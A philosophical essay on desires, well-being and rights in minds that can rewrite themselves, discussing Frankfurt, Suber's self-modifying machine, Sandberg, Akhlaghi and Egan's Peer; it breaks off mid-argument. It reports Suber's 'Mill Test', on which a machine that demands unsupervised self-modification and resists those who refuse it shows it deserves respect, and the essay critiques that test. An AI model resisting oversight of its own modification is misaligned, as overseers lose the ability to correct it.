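# Desires and rights in minds that can change everything about themselves

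## What desires, interests and rights are, and what complete self-modification would mean

Complete self-modification is the power to change any feature of one's own mind at will, including what one wants and values. No human has this power. People change their tastes slowly and indirectly, through habit, treatment or luck, and they never chose most of what they want. Philosophers and novelists have imagined minds without this limit. Ordinary ideas about welfare and rights developed for creatures that are largely stuck with their desires, so those ideas are hard to apply to such minds.

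Suppose a mind of this kind is lonely. It can find company, delete its desire for company so that being alone no longer bothers it, or make itself want solitude, which it already has. A lonely person can try all three but has little control over whether they stop wanting company. The imagined mind can change these desires as easily as it can find company, and probably with fewer resources.

A mind that can change everything about itself raises three questions. Does it really have desires if it can drop any of them at any moment? Is getting what it wants good for it if it could as easily have wanted something else? Do other people still owe it anything, such as the freedom to seek company, once it no longer cares about having it? The answers depend on what a desire is, what it means for something to be good for someone, and what a right is, and philosophers disagree about all three.

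### Desire

If Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself a cup. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant, dislike having none, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The main theories of desire differ over which of these effects make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it.

The most widely held theory explains desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This counts too many things as desires. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, yet she does not want to. Defenders such as Michael Smith therefore add belief, so that someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Some cases are still a problem. Dennis Stampe's tennis player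 believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself, perhaps through nerves, disposes him to serve that way, though he does not want to fault. People also seem to want things that no action could secure, such as never having been born, which an action theorist may have to class as wishes rather than desires.

Other philosophers explain desire in terms of feeling. They hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson, who defends a theory of this sort, thinks there could conceivably be creatures that feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act, and that they would desire whatever would please them.

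Another old view, perhaps that of Socrates, is that to desire something is to believe it is good. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. Their view allows that someone can believe a visit to the dentist is good without wanting to go at all. Some philosophers combine the theories and count any state as a desire if it has enough of the features these theories describe.

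What the lonely mind would have to remove to stop wanting company depends on what desires are. If they are dispositions to act, it would remove its disposition to seek others out. If they are dispositions to feel pleasure, it would remove its disposition to feel glad in company and low without it. The change is stranger if desires are beliefs about what is good, because the mind would have to stop believing that company is good without having learned anything new about it.

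That strangeness has to do with what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, call direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas the world should come to match our desires. If Nora believes there is tea in the tin and finds it empty, she ought to drop the belief. The empty tin gives her no such reason to drop her desire for tea, and if anything it gives her a reason to go to the shop. A mind that deletes a desire because it is unsatisfied treats it like a belief that has turned out to be false.

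The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that philosophers still disagree about what direction of fit literally is. Some read it normatively, as a claim about what ought to conform to what. Others read it causally, as a claim that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. If the causal reading is right, a self-modifying mind that habitually changes its desires to fit the world lacks the pattern that distinguishes desires. On the normative reading, it may have genuine desires but be handling them badly.

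In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list this notion among several assumptions that they invite readers to scrutinise, the main one being that desires are motivational states. *Pleasure and Desire* denies outright that desires have this direction of fit. It holds that desires represent how valuable the options are, in an adaptive sense, and can be correct or incorrect just as beliefs can. If so, a mind that deleted its desire for company could be mistaken about the value of company.

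### Desires about desires

A desire can be about another desire. Wanting a snack is a first-order desire, and wanting to lose the craving, or not to act on it, is a second-order one. Harry Frankfurt made this distinction central to the theory of persons in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), where his main examples are drug addicts.

The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the desire not to take it to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a milder example, wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. The wanton addict has the same conflicting first-order desires but, according to course notes from Pomona College, no preference about which of them wins. Frankfurt thinks that second-order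 volitions are essential to being a person, so on his view the wanton is not one. The willing addict is content with his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would act to regain his desire for the drug if he lost it, which makes him the most similar of the three to a mind that modifies itself.

For Frankfurt, a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing the desires that move him into line with his second-order volitions. The willing addict does not do this. As T. M. Scanlon explains, he acts freely and is responsible for what he does, but his craving and his approval of it just happen to coincide. A mind capable of complete self-modification would never have to rely on such a coincidence, because it could immediately give itself any desire it wanted to have.

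But second-order desires do not always express a person's deeper self. Some desires are intrinsic, meaning that one wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and others are instrumental, meaning that one wants it as a means to something else. Someone woken by a drunken reveller may want to yell at him and also want not to act on that desire, simply because she does not want rocks thrown at her window. Her second-order desire is instrumental, a matter of prudence. The lonely mind's wish to be rid of its desire for company might also be instrumental, because loneliness hurts and deleting the desire would stop the pain.

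### Needs, interests and well-being

People can need things they do not want, as a newborn needs vitamins it does not know about. They also have interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. A person can want something that is not in their interests. In an example from Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

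Eating the pie is not in the man's interests overall, because it will make him sick and the sickness will frustrate his other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike. Heathwood points out that "in his interests" can also mean "good in itself for him", leaving the effects aside. In that narrower sense, it may well be good for the man to have a piece of pie that he very much wants.

The remark comes from a defence of the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and badly to the extent that she does not. Her desire is satisfied if what she wants happens, even if she never knows about it or feels any satisfaction. Hedonists hold instead that only pleasure is good in itself for anyone, and only pain is bad in itself. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are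 good for a person whatever her attitude to them.

The theories differ on how to assess the lonely mind's options. A hedonist would compare only how pleasant each one would be. An objective-list theorist who has friendship on the list will think that the mind loses something by staying alone, however contented it has made itself. For a desire theorist, finding company satisfies the mind's original desire. Making itself want solitude also leaves it with a satisfied desire, while deleting the desire for company leaves it with nothing to satisfy or frustrate. Versions of desire theory differ on whether a desire made to order counts for as much as one that was already there, and the verdict on the desire machine thought experiment depends on the answer.

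Heathwood traces some of the theory's appeal to Peter Railton's principle that what is good for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit people by giving them things that will never appeal to them. But a mind that can decide what appeals to it can also decide, to that extent, what can benefit it.

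### Rights

The word "right" covers several relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished early in the twentieth century. The important one here is the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. If B breaks that duty, B wrongs A in particular. A rightholder often also has a power over the claim, meaning the ability to change who owes what. For example, a householder who invites her neighbour in waives her claim that he stay off her property.

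Someone who waives a right releases others from a duty they owe. The duty must be owed before it can be waived, so waiving it differs from no longer being owed it. A mind that deletes its wish for company does not seem to have released anyone from a duty. Whether deleting the wish ends a duty that others owed it depends on what rights are for.

Interest theorists hold that rights further the interests of those who hold them. On the account of Joseph Raz, the best-known interest theorist, a being capable of having rights has one when, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is reason enough to hold others to a duty. H. L. A. Hart defended the rival will theory, on which a right gives its holder control over another's duty. The rightholder is, in his phrase, "a small scale sovereign", who may insist that the duty be performed or waive it.

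Each theory handles some cases badly. Will theorists have to deny that infants and comatose adults have rights, since neither can exercise control, and they cannot recognise a right that its holder is unable to waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. Interest theorists have the opposite problem, because some interests ground no right. A man may have a powerful interest in the lottery paying out on his wife's winning ticket, but he has no right that it pay her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Leif Wenar's proposal to tie claims to what beings want as members of their kind, which would make a claim depend less on what one individual happens to want.

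The two main theories of rights raise different questions when a self-modifying mind deletes a desire. An interest theorist has to work out whether the mind lost the interest along with the desire, which depends on what makes a life go well. If friendship is good for the mind whether or not it wants friends, it still has an interest in being free to seek them after deleting the desire. A will theorist can ignore the desire and ask only whether the mind still has the power to insist on a right or waive it.

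### Power over one's own mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a future in which nobody's labour serves any practical purpose and human nature has become fully malleable. Bostrom uses the term "autopotency" for a being's complete power over itself, including its inner states. In a review of the book, the writer Calum Chace glosses "plasticity and autopotency" together as the ability to modify one's own mental states. Autopotency is slightly broader than complete self-modification because it also includes power over the body, but for most purposes the two are equivalent. Neither includes power over anyone else, so a lonely mind can make itself content to be alone but cannot make a friend appear by rewriting itself.

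Imagined cases involve different degrees of this power. Suber's machine, which can rewrite its own code, has all of it, while other characters and patients have only part. If the lonely mind could change only its feelings, it could stop feeling the pain of loneliness and still want company, much as a traveller can want to be home without being miserable. If it could change its desires, it could remove the desire for company or install a different one. If it could change its capacity to desire, it could turn itself into something that wants nothing, not even to stay as it is.

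Where we draw these lines depends on our theory of desire. If a desire is just a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, then a mind that permanently removes those feelings also removes the desire. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning. On his theory, a creature could want sunny days without feeling anything about them or doing anything to bring them about, so a mind could turn off all its feelings and still have many desires.

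A mind with power over its desires would surpass people mainly in its control of intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Nora needs no special power to stop wanting to walk to the shop when she hears it has shut, because she only wanted to go for the tea. A hockey fan who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake cannot stop by deciding to. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that philosophers have neglected this sort of control. He distinguishes the freedom to change what one cares about from freedom of action and freedom of the will, and considers it central to being a person. Caring also involves more than one desire. On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, to care about someone is to be moved to act for her welfare, to attend to how she is doing, to fear for her when she is in danger and to feel relief when the danger passes. A mind that wanted to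 stop caring about a friend would have to change all of these together.

A mind that can remove its own capacity to desire may be able to use that power only once. If nothing acts unless it wants something, a mind that has removed this capacity has no motive to restore it, even if it still has all the tools to do so. Some philosophers think that judging something to be good can move someone to act without any prior desire. On their view, the mind could still restore its capacity to desire, provided it had left its judgement intact.

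## Suber's machine that can rewrite its own code

In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Peter Suber asks whether it is ever right to protect an intelligent machine by stopping it from rewriting itself. He was a philosopher at Earlham College in Indiana when he posted the essay online in 2001. His machine has nearly complete power over its own mind, and he is mostly interested in how it could harm itself with that power.

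### The machine

Suber asks us to imagine a machine that passes every fair test of being a person, though he does not claim that one will ever exist. He counts a test as unfair if it requires human ancestors. The machine makes decisions according to its own preferences, values and desires, and its experiences can satisfy or frustrate it. It can read, understand and revise its own source code. The code is in a language such as LISP, which the computer interprets as it runs, so any revision takes effect at once.

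The machine is free, in Suber's sense, if others let it decide by its own preferences and it has the physical means to carry out its decisions. It suffers harm if someone or something denies it what it desires or forces it to endure what it desires to avoid.

Suber distinguishes deep changes to a mind from shallow ones. Caffeine makes a person a little more alert without changing how her mind is built. Becoming able to believe anything she liked, or to see at a glance that there were two hundred coins on a table, would be a deep change. Brain surgery can make deep changes, but it is crude. Programming can be both deep and precise, and Suber says that until very recently no being had such a tool for changing itself.

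The machine can change any line of its code exactly as it intends and still have little idea what the change will do to its mind. It could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but to make funnier jokes it would have to experiment, which Suber thinks is about as hazardous as experimenting with brain surgery. A misplaced semicolon could leave it unable to understand the damage, let alone repair it. Precise control over its code may not give the machine precise control over its desires, because a desire for company could be as hard to find in a long program as in a brain.

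Hardware and mathematics both limit what the machine can do. If it keeps doubling the size of some data structure, it will eventually run out of memory. There are also problems that no program can solve, however much memory it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop running. Suber adds problems that a program could solve in principle but that might take more time or memory than the universe can provide. Neither limit protects the machine's desires from change. If it were frustrated at being unable to solve the halting problem, it could still remove its desire to solve it.

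Suber stipulates, without argument, that the machine has desires. He uses the word broadly to include values and standards, and says in a note that a machine desires something when its conflicting tendencies, norms and criteria, taken together, favour it. A chess program might have desires in that sense. Whether the machine has desires in a fuller sense depends on which theory of desire is right, and if it kept rewriting its desires to suit its circumstances, it would not meet the requirements of some theories.

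Suber defines harm in terms of desire, and he counts it as harm if self-modification leaves the machine stultified, cold and numb, which he says could happen. Yet a machine that has gone numb and does not mind is getting everything it wants. To call its numbness a harm, he has to appeal either to what it wanted before or to an idea of harm that does not depend on desire. He leaves the second option open by declining to say how his concept of harm relates to other concepts of harm.

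### Desire surfing

A machine that crashes after rewriting its code has clearly harmed itself, but it is harder to judge a change that leaves the machine working and makes it want something it used to despise. In one of Suber's examples, a machine sets out to find the secret of joy and concludes, like some Greek sages, that tranquillity is better, which Suber counts as learning. In another, a machine tries to become less narcissistic and ends up pursuing its own ends at the expense of others, even by violence. He also imagines a machine that tries to cure its migraines, makes a mistake, and can no longer stop itself from bringing them on, though they hurt as much as ever.

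The machine might revise its code to satisfy desire A and, as a side effect, acquire desire B. It then revises its code again to satisfy B, which leaves it with desire C, and so on. Suber calls this desire surfing. He sees no reason why it should ever stop, or why all the desires along the way should be harmless or acceptable by the machine's earlier standards.

Suppose a machine wants to finish its ninth symphony. It edits its code so that it can work longer without getting bored, and the edit also makes it enjoy repetition for its own sake. Because it now wants more repetition, it edits its hearing so that a single repeated note sounds as rich to it as an orchestra. That edit makes other people's voices unbearable, so the machine now wants to sit by itself listening to one note instead of writing a symphony.

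The machine did this to itself and agreed to every edit, and Suber thinks this removes much of the basis for condemning the result. It would have been a horrible imposition if someone else had done it. He compares the machine to adults who are happy to have become something their younger selves would have deplored. He sees no justification for stepping in as long as no one else gets hurt. He adds that the machine must consent before the change, because otherwise someone could make a person vile, make them like it, and then point to their approval.

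It is not clear that the machine's consent meets this condition. The machine agreed only to become less easily bored. Its love of repetition was an unforeseen side effect, which it approved of only after the change. That looks like retroactive consent. At most, the machine agreed beforehand to the risk that its desires would change unpredictably. People can agree to such risks, as when a patient has brain surgery knowing that it may alter her personality, but the machine would have to know that it was taking the risk.

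Suber partly concedes the point in a note. If the machine has desire B only because it performed amateur surgery on itself under the influence of desire A, he says, one could regard the consents that arise from B as based on mistake or coercion. He treats this as a possible exception, but all the machines he has chosen to write about are amateurs, because they have precise tools and imprecise knowledge of themselves. The exception could therefore cover most desire surfing.

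The machine that came to prefer tranquillity did so by examining joy while its judgement was working properly, whereas the composer came to love repetition because of an edit unrelated to whether repetition is worth loving. Consent that comes from a new desire seems more trustworthy if the machine can still compare that desire with what it used to want and undo the edit.

A machine can validly consent to each edit without consenting to where the edits lead. The composer might have refused the first edit if someone had shown it the last. (Whether a rational agent would risk its present goals this way is a separate question.) Consent at each step is a good reason to think that nobody else has wronged the machine, but a much weaker reason to think that things have gone well for it.

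### The machine that wants to drink

Some changes of desire are deliberate. Suber applies Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to an alcoholic who wants to drink and also wants to lose that desire. He says that knowing what to do about this is easy for a human being compared with finding the will to do it every day until it becomes a habit. A machine may struggle to find out which parts of its code produce the craving, but removing them then takes patience and no willpower.

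Once the machine has done the research and has a file ready that would remove its craving, it only has to push a button to run it. Suber thinks it will do so only if its desire to quit is stronger than its desire to drink. He calls a machine reform-minded if its second-order desires are stronger than the first-order desires they conflict with. Such a machine will run the file and lose its craving. A reform-averse machine, which wants to drink more than it wants to lose the craving, will not run the file. If its wish to quit makes it feel guilty whenever it drinks, it may even write another file to remove that wish, so that it can drink without guilt.

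Suber concludes that self-modification favours the stronger desire, whether it is first-order or second-order. He had hoped that it would always serve second-order desires. Anyone who stopped a machine from modifying itself would then be subjecting it to cravings it did not want, which would be a strong argument for leaving such machines alone. Instead, whether a machine turns out to be reform-minded or reform-averse depends on much the same accidents as it does for a person.

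Suber admits that part of this is nearly a tautology, since no one can expect to do something while her contrary desires are stronger. If "stronger" only means "the one that wins", the claim can't be used to predict which desire will win. It is more informative if a desire's strength rises and falls, because the machine can then permanently fix the advantage of whichever desire is stronger when it edits itself. A person who resolves on Monday morning to stop drinking still has to keep to it on Friday night. A machine that is reform-minded for one minute on Monday can delete the craving then. If it waits until Friday, it may delete the resolution instead.

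Readers of *Devil's Offers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether this is worrying. One pointed out that a moment of weakness can ruin you, but you also need only a moment to approve protection against every later weakness. Another recalled a science fiction novel in which people can appoint a guardian to keep them, by force if necessary, from altering their own minds. A third replied that the person who signs such a contract can always cancel it. This is a problem for Suber's drinker, because protection that the machine can cancel will not help much on Friday night. Making the protection permanent would take away part of the machine's power to modify itself.

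Suber says that a reform-averse machine makes itself less free, because it has fewer choices and deliberating has less effect on what it does. But he also suggests measuring a being's freedom by how easily it can bring its first-order desires into line with its second-order ones. By that measure, a machine that has deleted its wish to quit has no problem, since nothing is left to conflict with its craving. Frankfurt would see a loss that this measure doesn't capture. If the machine deleted all its second-order volitions, it would become a wanton and so, on his view, would no longer be a person.

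### The case for stepping in

In his encyclopedia entry *Paternalism*, Suber (1999) defines paternalism as acting for another person's good without that person's consent. He contrasts it with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only to prevent harm to people who have not consented to that harm. If the machine is flying an airliner, the passengers can insist that it not rewrite its code until it lands. This is not paternalism, because they are protecting themselves, but the case is hard when the machine puts only itself at risk.

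Suber lists several arguments a paternalist could make. Losing some liberty may be less bad than mutilating oneself. Life, safety or happiness may matter more than liberty, or at least more than the liberty to harm oneself. The paternalist may only be doing what the machine would do for itself if it knew its own interests. And a machine that has made itself incompetent cannot exercise any liberty worth having until someone restores its competence. We already act on behalf of infants and people in comas, and a typing error could leave this machine in a similar state.

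Against this, Suber argues that every form of freedom is precious and that anyone who wants to limit one, even a new one, has to justify doing so. If a being could swing a five-dimensional arm through five-dimensional space, it would be wrong to stop it without a special reason, such as protecting bystanders. The machine's freedom to revise itself is greater than any human's, so there is more to lose by interfering. Its capacity to harm itself is also greater. Suber thinks both differences make the decision more important, but the first counts against interfering and the second counts in favor, and together they don't settle what to do. He ends by asking that a machine's competent but risky choices get the same respect that competent people deserve for theirs.

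The answer then depends on when a choice is competent. Suber says repeatedly that settling this requires a general theory of justified paternalism, which he does not supply. In his encyclopedia entry, he warns that people can get around the harm principle by defining harm broadly or valid consent narrowly. The machine makes both easy, because almost any change to a mind could count as harm in somebody's eyes, and almost any consent from an amateur could count as mistaken.

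Mill's example of justified interference is of limited help here. In it, we may stop a man who is about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. Suber reports that most people he has discussed the case with would stop the man to warn him, then let him cross if he still wanted to. They know that the bridge is unsafe, but there may be nobody who knows what the machine's next edit will do. An outsider could then warn the machine only that the result is uncertain.

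It is also unclear whose standards to use. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by an internal standard, set by the person's own evaluative point of view, including that of her ideal self, from judgements that are mistaken only by an outside standard. This distinction is easy to apply to a drinker who still wants to quit. It is harder to apply to the composer who now loves one note, because the edits replaced much of the point of view that would have set the internal standard. Anyone who restores the old composer on the grounds that it would have wanted this is treating the earlier point of view as the machine's real one.

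### Back-ups

Suber thinks that keeping a back-up copy protects a machine from bad edits much less than one might expect. If the machine agreed beforehand to let others restore it, and said clearly enough what would count as a botched edit, then its agreement is like a living will, and restoring it is permissible and kind. If it gave no such consent and is pleased with its new condition, restoring it is paternalism again. Suber compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the grounds that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert. Human living wills also raise the problem of whether the earlier self's wishes should count against the later one's.

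The machine could take its own precautions, such as giving an edit a time limit so that the old code returns automatically, or experimenting only when it has no important work to do and cannot hurt anyone. Suber likens this to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before he listens to the Sirens. But imposing these safeguards on a machine that has not competently agreed to them is still paternalism.

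The machine could also try out its changes on a copy. Suber calls the original Hal 1.0 and the edited copy Hal 1.1. Hal 1.0 might then delete the copy, delete itself because it prefers the copy, keep both, or adopt the changes and delete the copy. No outsider has to overrule either version. But if the machine is a person, the copy may be one too, and deleting it may be murder.

Suber also finds a trace of paternalism in this arrangement. Suppose Hal 1.0 wants to erase Hal 1.1, and Hal 1.1 wants to erase Hal 1.0. Each wants "Hal" to be a version that the other would rather not be. People do something milder to their future selves when they pour away all the alcohol in the house. Whether Hal may do the same to a copy depends partly on whether the two are morally one person, which Suber leaves open. If they are two people, trying out an edit on a copy shifts the danger to someone else.

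### The Mill Test

Suber's arguments apply only to machines that are persons, so he needs a way to recognise them. He starts from Mill's claims that people of strong character rebel against unjustified paternalism, and that they should. Suber proposes to watch for the same rebellion in machines. When a machine demands the right to modify itself without supervision, and resists those who deny it that right for its own good, we will know that it is the sort of person who deserves respect. He calls this the Mill Test and offers it as a substitute for endless debate about whether a machine is a moral person.

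An advantage of the test is that people can observe whether a machine passes. But a program could produce the demand without wanting anything, so the test works only if we already have some reason to think the machine means it. The test could also miss a real person, because a mind with complete power over its desires could delete its resentment instead of acting on it, and would then cause no trouble. Mill's claims are about human beings, who cannot easily stop minding when others push them around.

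### A right to change, and a right to stay the same

A machine that demands a right to modify itself may not have one. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) derives a right to modify oneself from more familiar rights. He argues that the right to life is not worth much without a right to seek happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, so they need the freedom to pursue their own. They cannot be free if their bodies are not, so they have a right to their bodies. If someone's happiness depends on changing her body, she has a right to change it. Sandberg extends this to the brain, because our thinking is not separate from our bodies.

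Sandberg calls this right morphological freedom, and it is a negative right. If you want green skin, others may not stop you, but they do not have to help. Nor may anyone force you to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing everyone with a disability, including people who see their disability as part of who they are. Forcing the treatment on them would violate their freedom even if it worked.

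Sandberg's argument suits someone who wants to change her body to pursue her idea of happiness, but the self-modifying machine may want to change its idea of happiness. Sandberg explicitly leaves out deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, which he groups with mental illness as cases where volition becomes problematic. He can fairly say that hard cases do not refute a general principle, but every change Suber's machine makes to what it wants is one of these hard cases.

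*Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) discusses choices that change what a person wants. Akhlaghi takes the idea of a transformative experience from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Such an experience teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and changes your core preferences, values and desires. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Akhlaghi imagines that Adam is deciding whether to have a child, and his brother Charlie is wondering whether to try to stop him.

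Akhlaghi proposes that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become through a choice like Adam's. He calls this the right to revelatory autonomy and grounds it in the value of making oneself. Others have a duty not to interfere, which can rule out even rational argument if Charlie pushes it too hard or speaks as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. Akhlaghi sees two problems with instead letting Charlie interfere if fatherhood would be bad for Adam or would not maximise Adam's expected utility. Nobody can know what fatherhood will be like for Adam until he is a father, and even if Charlie knew, he could not tell whether to consult the interests Adam has now or the ones he would have afterwards.

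Other considerations can outweigh the right. Akhlaghi thinks we may stop someone from killing people to discover who he would become, and may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body out of the same curiosity. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core values. We need a much better reason to interfere with someone's decision to go to university than with her decision to eat her first cheeseburger.

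Akhlaghi's right suits desire surfing well. It belongs to whoever is choosing now, so the machine has it at every step, and outsiders do not have to work out what its future self will want. But the right gives the most protection to the deepest changes, which could also do the machine the most damage. It also depends on the machine having something to discover. A machine that fully understood its own code could foresee exactly which desires an edit would give it, though perhaps not what it would be like to have them. Its right might then weaken as its edits became safer, which would be strange.

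Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that Akhlaghi has found a new right. They argue that his account handles the problem of knowledge no better than the accounts he rejects. They also think the right he describes cannot hold for many transformative choices, and would hold for many choices unlikely to transform anyone. But they accept that interfering in other people's transformative choices is much harder to justify than we usually assume. If they are right about that, the machine may have a good case for being left alone even without a special right to revise itself.

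Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, broadly accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right to refuse. In the film *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that her future son will lead humanity in a war against machines. Silver changes the story so that a visitor from the future demands that she have the child. Perhaps she ought to, given what is at stake, but Silver thinks the demand would still wrong her, because she has a right to affirm who she has been by choosing not to transform herself. He grounds this right, too, in self-authorship, which he thinks a being needs to have values of its own instead of merely following urges.

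People have this right whether or not the life they have made is good, but they can forfeit it by wronging others. Silver suggests that a persistent bully may have done so. He also accepts the awkward consequence that someone who has only just become autonomous lacks the right, because they have no autonomous past to affirm. This would apply to a machine on its first day, when all its desires came from its programmers. They might wrong it less by rewriting it then than ten years later.

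By then the machine may have revised itself a thousand times, and it is unclear how much of this Silver could count as self-authorship. The composer chose all its edits but not its love of repetition. Silver also suggests that people owe it to themselves to affirm their autonomy, and that changing on a whim would be a failure of self-respect. People have little opportunity to change their values on a whim, because doing so takes years. The machine could change its values several times in an afternoon, and if Akhlaghi is right, other people would usually have to let it.

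## Peer in Permutation City: a character who chooses his own passions

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), deliberately gives himself passions as odd as that of Suber's composer, who came to love a single repeated note without meaning to. Peer is a Copy, a computer simulation made from a scan of the brain of David Hawthorne, a marketing executive who fell to his death while rock climbing. His exoself, software that is not itself conscious, can adjust any part of his simulated brain and body. He can also load a saved state of mind by choosing its icon from a menu.

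Early in the novel, Peer is climbing down the outside of an endless skyscraper. He has removed any need or desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, and the climb gives him the purest joy he can imagine. Later he complains that it would be undignified to stow away inside somebody else's software, and his companion Kate, another Copy, tells him he could choose not to care. He refuses, saying that he still has a core personality and that "equanimity is death". On the skyscraper he only got rid of distractions, and he still has goals and desires when he leaves it.

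They do stow away, as duplicates of themselves, in a virtual city built for rich Copies. Thousands of years later, Peer is in a workshop making table legs. He has made 162,329 and can think of nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he studied higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory, which nobody else will ever read. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets. His exoself gives him a new vocation at random every few decades, and each one engrosses him completely while it lasts. He has kept only a few attachments fixed, including his interest in Kate, whom he has not seen for almost ten years.

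Kate calls Peer's vocations prosthetic interests. She wants him to choose them more carefully, or to let himself get bored and move on, as people used to. Peer replies that she is dissatisfied most of the time, and that allowing this is as deliberate and arbitrary as anything he does to himself. He is right that someone who could remove a desire has some responsibility for keeping it, but keeping a desire is not quite the same as installing it. Kate did not install her longing to live among other people, whereas Peer's love of woodwork began with a random selection.

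In *Complex Novelty*, a 2008 post about what would make a very long life worth living, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the passage about the table legs utterly horrifying. He can imagine carving one leg if it taught him something, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing new. He thinks Peer might as well have modified himself to enjoy noughts and crosses, and he takes the table legs as a sign that Peer has run out of better things to do. One commenter points out that the exoself chooses Peer's passions at random, so the table legs just happened to come after mathematics. The novel supports this reading. Another commenter doubts that solving one more pointless mathematical problem would be better than making one more table leg.

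Yudkowsky complains that Peer's passions are unworthy of him. Even if they are, they could still be real desires, though not necessarily Peer's own.

### Whether Peer has desires

Someone could use the contrast in direction of fit between beliefs and desires to argue that a mind that keeps editing itself does not want anything:

1. A desire disposes its holder to change the world so that the world matches the desire.
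2. If a mind always deletes a state when the world resists it, that state does not dispose the mind to change the world.
3. Such a state is therefore not a desire.
4. A mind that always edits itself when the world resists has only states of this kind.
5. Such a mind therefore has no desires.

A mind might seem to want tea, find the tin empty and instantly stop wanting it. If it responded to every other obstacle the same way, it would never go to the shop, ask a neighbour or put up with being thirsty.

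The argument does not apply to a mind that has this power but seldom uses it. Kate has much the same tools as Peer, but she has spent thousands of years envying the Elysians, the inhabitants of the city where she is hiding. She spies on them constantly and drags Peer along to watch their meetings. She keeps her envy even though it achieves nothing. If being able to delete a desire meant that it was no longer a desire, a smoker would stop wanting cigarettes as soon as she had a reliable cure, before she had taken it.

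Peer edits himself much more often, but the argument does not apply to him either. His exoself changes his vocation at random intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. He rarely meets obstacles, because he designed the workshop and the trees that supply the timber, and if a table leg splits on the lathe, he can make another. His desire is therefore seldom tested, but a disposition can exist without being tested, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile.

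The second step is doubtful even for the mind that gives up at the first obstacle. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell making it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass will never break, but until he casts the spell it is as fragile as any other glass of its kind. Likewise, the mind may be disposed to go to the shop until the moment it deletes that disposition. It would also have made the tea if the tin had been full. So it seems to have desires, though very easily discouraged ones.

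The mind also needs some reason to edit itself. If it deletes its desire for tea because it wants to avoid frustration, it still has the desire to avoid frustration. That desire disposes it to change the world, since its own mind is part of the world. A defender of the argument could instead suppose that the deletion is automatic and has no motive. The argument might then succeed against a mind whose every goal vanishes as soon as pursuing it takes any effort. On theories that explain desire in terms of feeling, even this mind could want tea for as long as the thought of tea pleased it.

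### A will without limits

Peer probably has desires, then, but they may not be his own. On Frankfurt's early view, that depends on whether Peer wants them to move him. Enríquez (2017), in *Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity*, explains that for Frankfurt, identifying with a desire means accepting it, which does not require approving of it or having reasons for it. Peer accepts whatever vocation his exoself gives him and describes the scheme as perfect. By this standard, his passion for table legs is his own.

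The philosopher P. S. Greenspan discusses a smoker who keeps failing to quit while she is writing a paper. She might persuade herself that she is a smoker by temperament, and so stop feeling torn. Greenspan compares her to Frankfurt's willing addict, who acts freely but does not have a free will. Peer, who can give himself any craving he likes, seems to have more freedom of the will than any human being.

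Frankfurt came to think that too much of this freedom would be self-defeating, and he argues for this in two later essays, "Rationality and the Unthinkable" and "On the Necessity of Ideals". Having more options is usually good for people, because they can use their preferences to choose among them. But suppose a person can also choose her preferences and priorities. Before she can decide what to do, she has to decide what to care about, and she needs some standard for deciding that. If she can change every standard too, nothing about her is settled enough to guide the choice, and whatever she decides will be arbitrary. Frankfurt thinks a person whose will has no fixed character can't be autonomous, because autonomy is self-government and she has no self to do the governing.

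Frankfurt argues that a will gets its character from the actions that are unthinkable for it. In one of his examples, a mother concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption and decides to do so. When the time comes, she cannot bring herself to hand the child over, although she still thinks it would be best and nothing is physically stopping her. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. An unwilling addict also cannot do what he has decided to do, but he wants to overcome his inability and the mother does not. Her inability comes from her love for the child, and she does not want to be someone who could give the child away.

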